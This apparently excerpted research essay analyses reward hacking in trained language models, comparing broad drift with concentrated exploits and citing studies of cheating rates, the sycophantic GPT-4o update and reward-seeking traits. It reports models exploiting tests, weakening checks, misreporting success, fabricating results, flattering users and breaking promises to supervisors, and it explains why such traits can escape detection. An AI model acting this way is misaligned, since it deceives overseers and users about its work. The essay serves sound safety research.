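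Researchers disagree about how much new ability such training creates. In a related mathematics model, Du and colleagues tested 29 problems that the original model got wrong with its most likely answer and the trained model got right. In 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. This fits the picture of a tilted base policy, in which training makes good outputs more common rather than creating new ones. Du and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025) for the same conclusion. For the opposing view, they cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who report that training on checkable answers encourages correct reasoning, and *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged training can teach models to solve problems that the original model could not solve.

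A comparison with prompting supports both views. Showing the original model a few worked examples raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% reached by training. On harder competition problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Examples alone therefore produced nearly all of the gain from training on the easy problems, but only about a third of it on the hard ones. Making good solutions more likely also helps anyone who asks the model only once.

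In one heavily trained run, the model did find a shortcut. It learned to give only the final answer in the required format, which shortened its answers to the training problems from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. The change was limited to those problems, and the model still wrote solutions of normal length on new ones.

### How often models exploit their tests

In coding and agent tasks, the reward often depends on whether a program passes its tests, and exploits are easier to recognise. A model may read the hidden answers or alter the checking code. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR varied the instructions for a task and found reward hacking in 80% of cases with the original prompt. According to a table that Rogero reproduces, the rate was still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer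 probably intended.

Rates in 2026 vary widely with the model and the task:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to exploit about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark.
- The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. It judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
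- A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) gives a rate of at least 16% among successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more.
- Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions for models that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

Rogero gives the MirrorCode, Cursor and Transluce figures. They have different denominators, so they do not show a trend. The Cursor figure comes closest to a share of the gain because it counts only successes, but it depends on the reviewing model's judgment.

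Cheating can have a very large effect on a measured score. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. The test uses over 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. OpenAI's system card for the model also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results"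 (quoted in R&D World).

When a reward can only be 0 or 1, the share of the gain that comes from the top 1% of outputs is a poor measure of how concentrated the gain is. Those outputs can add at most 0.01 to the mean reward, or about 3% of a gain of 0.3, even if every success comes from one exploit. A single exploit can therefore supply most of the gain by appearing in many outputs, none of which has an unusually high reward. It can be found only by inspecting how the model succeeded.

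These rates were also measured after training, so they do not show how much reward the models earned from exploits during training. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which reinforcement learning was associated with more reward hacking, and models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. The two-behaviour model described earlier may explain the second result. When a model can rarely solve a task, the honest strategy earns almost nothing, so the exploit has a larger advantage.

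The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which Rogero also cites, found the same general trend, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheat less.

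## Is a broad drift safer than a concentrated exploit?

Suppose training can raise the average proxy reward by 0.1 standard deviations in two ways. In a drift, every output scores 0.1 standard deviations higher. In a concentrated exploit, one output in 1,000 scores 100 standard deviations higher and the rest do not change. The two resulting policies may differ greatly in how much harm they do and how soon anyone notices.

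The argument that drift is safer has three premises: small shifts keep outputs close to familiar ones, they also raise true quality somewhat, and harm grows faster than the size of an error.

### Closeness to familiar outputs

For Gaussian scores, the drift is a tilt of the base policy with θ = 0.1. It multiplies the probability of an output with score x by exp(0.1x − 0.005), so an output three standard deviations above average becomes only 34% more likely. Tests of the base policy remain informative after such a drift. If 1% of its outputs contain some fault, and none of those scores more than three standard deviations above average, the fault can appear in at most 1.34% of outputs after the drift. But an exploit with a base probability of one in a million has become 1,000 times as likely, and a test of 3,000 base-policy outputs would almost certainly have missed it.

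This holds for single outputs but not for the policies as a whole. The drift's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.005 nats and the exploit's is 0.006, so a KL penalty would hardly distinguish them.

Small shifts can also add up. After thirty shifts of 0.1 in the same direction, only about 1 in 740 of the base policy's outputs score higher than a typical new one, and the original tests are no longer much of a guide.

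In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives one reason to find gradual change reassuring. Training modifies policies that already succeed, so a policy may learn to do roughly the right thing before harmful strategies are sophisticated enough to earn much reward. He doubts that this protection lasts. Once a system is sophisticated enough but still understands its goal imperfectly, becoming slightly more inclined to seek influence could raise its reward as much as understanding the goal slightly better.

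### Quality that comes with the score

If quality and proxy reward are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, a drift of 0.1 in the score changes average quality by 0.1ρ standard deviations, or 0.07 at ρ = 0.7. The rent-seeking experiments in the previous section give this premise some support. A stronger judge confirmed 34% to 59% of the gain in proxy reward by the end of training, and 93% after the first 50 steps in one run.

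Traits that the reward does not score, including harmful ones, can spread the same way. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature values. Over 20 updates, the average level of the features changed about as much as the Price equation predicted.

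The exploit doesn't improve quality, but it does little harm because it is rare. If its outputs are three standard deviations worse than average, they lower average quality by 0.003, while a drift with ρ = −0.3 lowers it by 0.03.

### Harm that grows faster than the error

Now suppose the whole gain is error, and an error of size e does harm in proportion to e^k. The average harm per output is 0.1^k for the drift and 100^k/1,000 for the exploit, so the exploit does

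1,000^(k−1)

times as much harm as the drift. If k = 2, the exploit is 1,000 times as harmful. If k = 1, the two are equal, and if k = ½, the drift is about 32 times as harmful. The comparison depends on whether harm is convex or concave in the error, just as the choice between an equal split and a single big jump depends on the shape of the negative log density.

Some harms are clearly convex. Advice to take 1% too much of a medicine is usually harmless, but advice to take ten times the dose can kill. Other harms have a ceiling. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one of the judges accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer. Such an answer harms a user no more than any other useless answer, however high its score. The size of an error in the reward can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it causes, and the premise that harm is convex needs checking separately for each kind of error.

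### The case against drift

A drift reaches every user, and no single output has to look wrong. Christiano expects one kind of AI catastrophe to develop this way. Machine learning helps people more with goals they can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than with goals they can't, such as fewer actual crimes. At first people notice when a measure stops matching the goal, and they improve the measure or restrict what the systems may do. As the systems become more complex, people have to find these corrections by trial and error, again guided by something easy to measure. Police forces might end up reducing complaints by suppressing them. People would really be getting richer for a while, and Christiano thinks they may never agree that things have gone wrong.

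*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to economies, cultures and states. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces. If AI replaces that work, one of the main reasons these systems serve people will be gone.

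The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. If a state responds by redistributing the profits from AI, citizens come to depend on the state while the state depends less on their work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while every AI system follows its instructions. It could also happen during rapid economic growth, which would hide the change.

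These arguments are based on incentives and concern something much larger than a shift in one model's scores. They support the claim that a drift could become catastrophic better than they support any estimate of how likely that is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. If the social disruption slowed that progress, the drift might slow too.

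### How many outputs it takes to notice

A drift isn't necessarily hard to detect. Suppose that a developer can measure true quality and that a drift has lowered it by 0.1 standard deviations in every output. The average of n outputs has a standard error of 1/√n. If the developer raises an alarm whenever the average is more than 1.645 standard errors below its old value, 5% of tests on an unchanged model will give a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of triggering the alarm, the drift must lower quality by 2.49 standard errors, which gives

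n = (2.49/0.1)² ≈ 620

The exploit appears at least once in n outputs with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That probability reaches 80% at about 1,600 outputs and 95% at about 3,000. For smaller average effects, the comparison reverses. The table assumes that the exploit is always worth 100 standard deviations and becomes rarer as the average effect shrinks.

| Average effect, in standard deviations | Outputs to detect the drift (80% / 95% chance) | Frequency of the exploit | Outputs to see the exploit once (80% / 95% chance) |
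|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 620 / 1,080 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 / 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 62,000 / 108,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 / 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 million / 10.8 million | 1 in 100,000 | 160,000 / 300,000 |

When the average effect is one tenth as large, detecting it takes 100 times as many outputs if it comes from a drift, but only ten times as many if it comes from an exploit. For an 80% chance of detection, the drift is harder to find than the exploit when the average effect is below about 0.04.

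The figures for drift are optimistic. They are based on knowing the old average exactly, and if the developer has to estimate it too, the comparison takes about 1,240 outputs from each model. If the ratings also contain random noise as large as the real variation in quality, that number doubles again. Errors that the judge shares with the proxy are a bigger problem, because if they hide nine tenths of the fall in quality, the developer needs 62,000 outputs instead of 620. The drift looks like an improvement on the proxy reward, however many outputs the developer examines.

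For whole societies, a suitable measure may not exist. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the systems they discuss have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. They suggest tracking indirect signs, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

The exploit is noticeable even without a measure of true quality, because ordinary variation in a Gaussian score practically never produces a value 100 standard deviations above average. A program can flag the output, and a person who reads it will usually see what happened. This advantage disappears when the reward can only be 0 or 1, as in many coding tasks.

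Testing can also miss exploits that are rare or need an unusual prompt. If an exploit occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing no examples of it. A service with a million daily answers would produce the exploit about ten times a day.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In the terms used earlier, this change was in one feature but broad across outputs.

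OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Under the formula for the shares of a high total, this can happen even if nobody changes an existing weight, because adding an independent component reduces every other component's share.

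Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results. A larger sample would not have prevented the mistake, since more ratings of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI could have tested the update against its own specification for how models should behave, which, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025), has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

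OpenAI reversed the drift quickly. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update still reached many people in those few days because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality.

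A slower version of the same change would have been harder to catch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose five updates each lowered quality by 0.02 standard deviations, and the developer compared 620 outputs from each one with the version before it. Each test would have only a 13% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. The same test comparing the fifth update with the original model would have an 80% chance, because the total drop would be 0.1 standard deviations. Gradual change is therefore much easier to detect if developers keep an old version as a fixed baseline.

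After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when comparisons among users look good.

### Thresholds

If harm occurs only when an output's error exceeds some threshold, which policy is worse depends on how high the threshold is. Suppose errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 before training. The drift adds 0.1 to every error, while the exploit adds 100 to one in 1,000.

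| Error at which harm occurs | Extra harmful outputs per million, drift | Extra harmful outputs per million, exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,400 | 840 |
| 2 | 5,970 | 980 |
| 3 | 520 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

The drift and the exploit are equally dangerous at a threshold of about 2.8. Misleading tone or mildly bad advice probably has a low threshold, so the drift does more damage. For an action such as deleting a company's database, the threshold is high and nearly all of the added danger comes from the exploit.

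### Accumulation and recovery

Harm can also build up over time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an accumulative loss of control, in which minor disruptions gradually weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Whether small harms accumulate like this depends on how quickly people and institutions recover from them.

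Suppose a drift adds one unit of harm each month, and a catastrophe follows if the total reaches 20. An exploit adds 100 units at once but has a 1% chance of occurring in any month, so it also adds one unit a month on average. If harm never fades, the drift reaches 20 after 20 months, while the exploit has an 18% chance of having occurred by then. If 10% of the existing harm fades each month, the drift levels off at 10 units and never causes the catastrophe, but a single exploit still does.

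The argument of Kulveit and colleagues implies that the rate of recovery is not fixed. People correct institutions through means such as votes, strikes and consumer choices, which lose force as institutions come to need people less. In the example, if the share of harm that fades each month falls from 10% to 4% while the monthly harm stays the same, the drift levels off at 25 units, above the threshold, instead of 10.

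If harm is convex in the error, each further shift of the same size also adds more harm than the last. Suppose harm equals the square of the error. The first shift of 0.1 then adds 0.01 to the average harm per output, while the tenth adds 0.19 because it raises the error from 0.9 to 1.0. Testing each update in isolation would underestimate this increase.

### Many copies of one model

Errors from many independent sources partly cancel. Suppose voters are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, their opinions follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and 1,000 advisers each shift the opinions of an equal share of them. If the shifts are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, they typically change the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the advisers are all copies of one model that shifts opinions by 0.1 in the same direction, the result changes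 from 50% to 54%. Someone reading that model's conversations one at a time might still find most of them reasonable.

Copies make exploits more dangerous too. If 1,000 independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If they are copies that fail under the same conditions, the average can still be one failure per day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000.

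The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe of this kind. A conflict or natural disaster causes a few automated systems to fail, and their failure worsens the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Christiano thinks such a collapse could follow a long, gradual drift in which society comes to depend on systems it can no longer replace. People who correct small failures well might also never see the medium-sized ones that would have warned them.

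### Exploits that become general traits

All these comparisons assume that an exploit affects only prompts like those on which the model learned it, which may not be true. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that training models on overt exploits also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results to models learning to pursue the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Training prompts that make the exploit an acceptable way to do the task can reduce the effect, but they do not reliably prevent it. An exploit that affects few training outputs can therefore cause a drift across many others.

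Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

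| Stage of OpenAI's o3 training run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions of o3 came from a capabilities training run without safety training, so the rates do not describe the released model. The models showed a similar trend on harmless matters of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, they increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

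The same method links exploits to the broader trait of reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests. This version's beliefs about the grader shifted a coding-style choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned a weaker tendency to exploit changed much less. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cautions that neither exploiting tests nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model may habitually skip difficult tests without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded.

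*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) provides a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and tests it on several models and training methods. Reward-seeking can spread because it slightly raises reward in many tasks. Suppose a trait adds 0.01 to the reward in each of 1,000 tasks, while a trick adds 1 in only one of them. If both start equally common and reinforcement in one task carries over fully to the rest, training reinforces the trait ten times as strongly as the trick overall.

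Real training may not meet these conditions. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, varied training favors reward-seeking if it improves performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The toy model also assumes that improving at a task through reward-seeking does not help with direct skills, or the reverse, which its author considers unrealistic. One commenter objected that it ignores the effort of learning each skill. If reward-seeking works only by using skills that the AI must learn for each task anyway, it may not be worth learning.

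Models already in use show signs of a similar trait. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at Redwood Research argues that these models have a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success, as well as various narrower bad habits, but calls this interpretation speculative.

A general trait of this kind has a single cause, like a concentrated exploit, but it affects many outputs and tasks, like a drift. It can also escape both detection methods described earlier. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model's outputs can be as good as those of a model that shares the developers' aims. In that case, average quality does not fall and no output has a suspicious score. Højmark and colleagues could tell the two kinds of model apart only by changing what the models believed about the grader.
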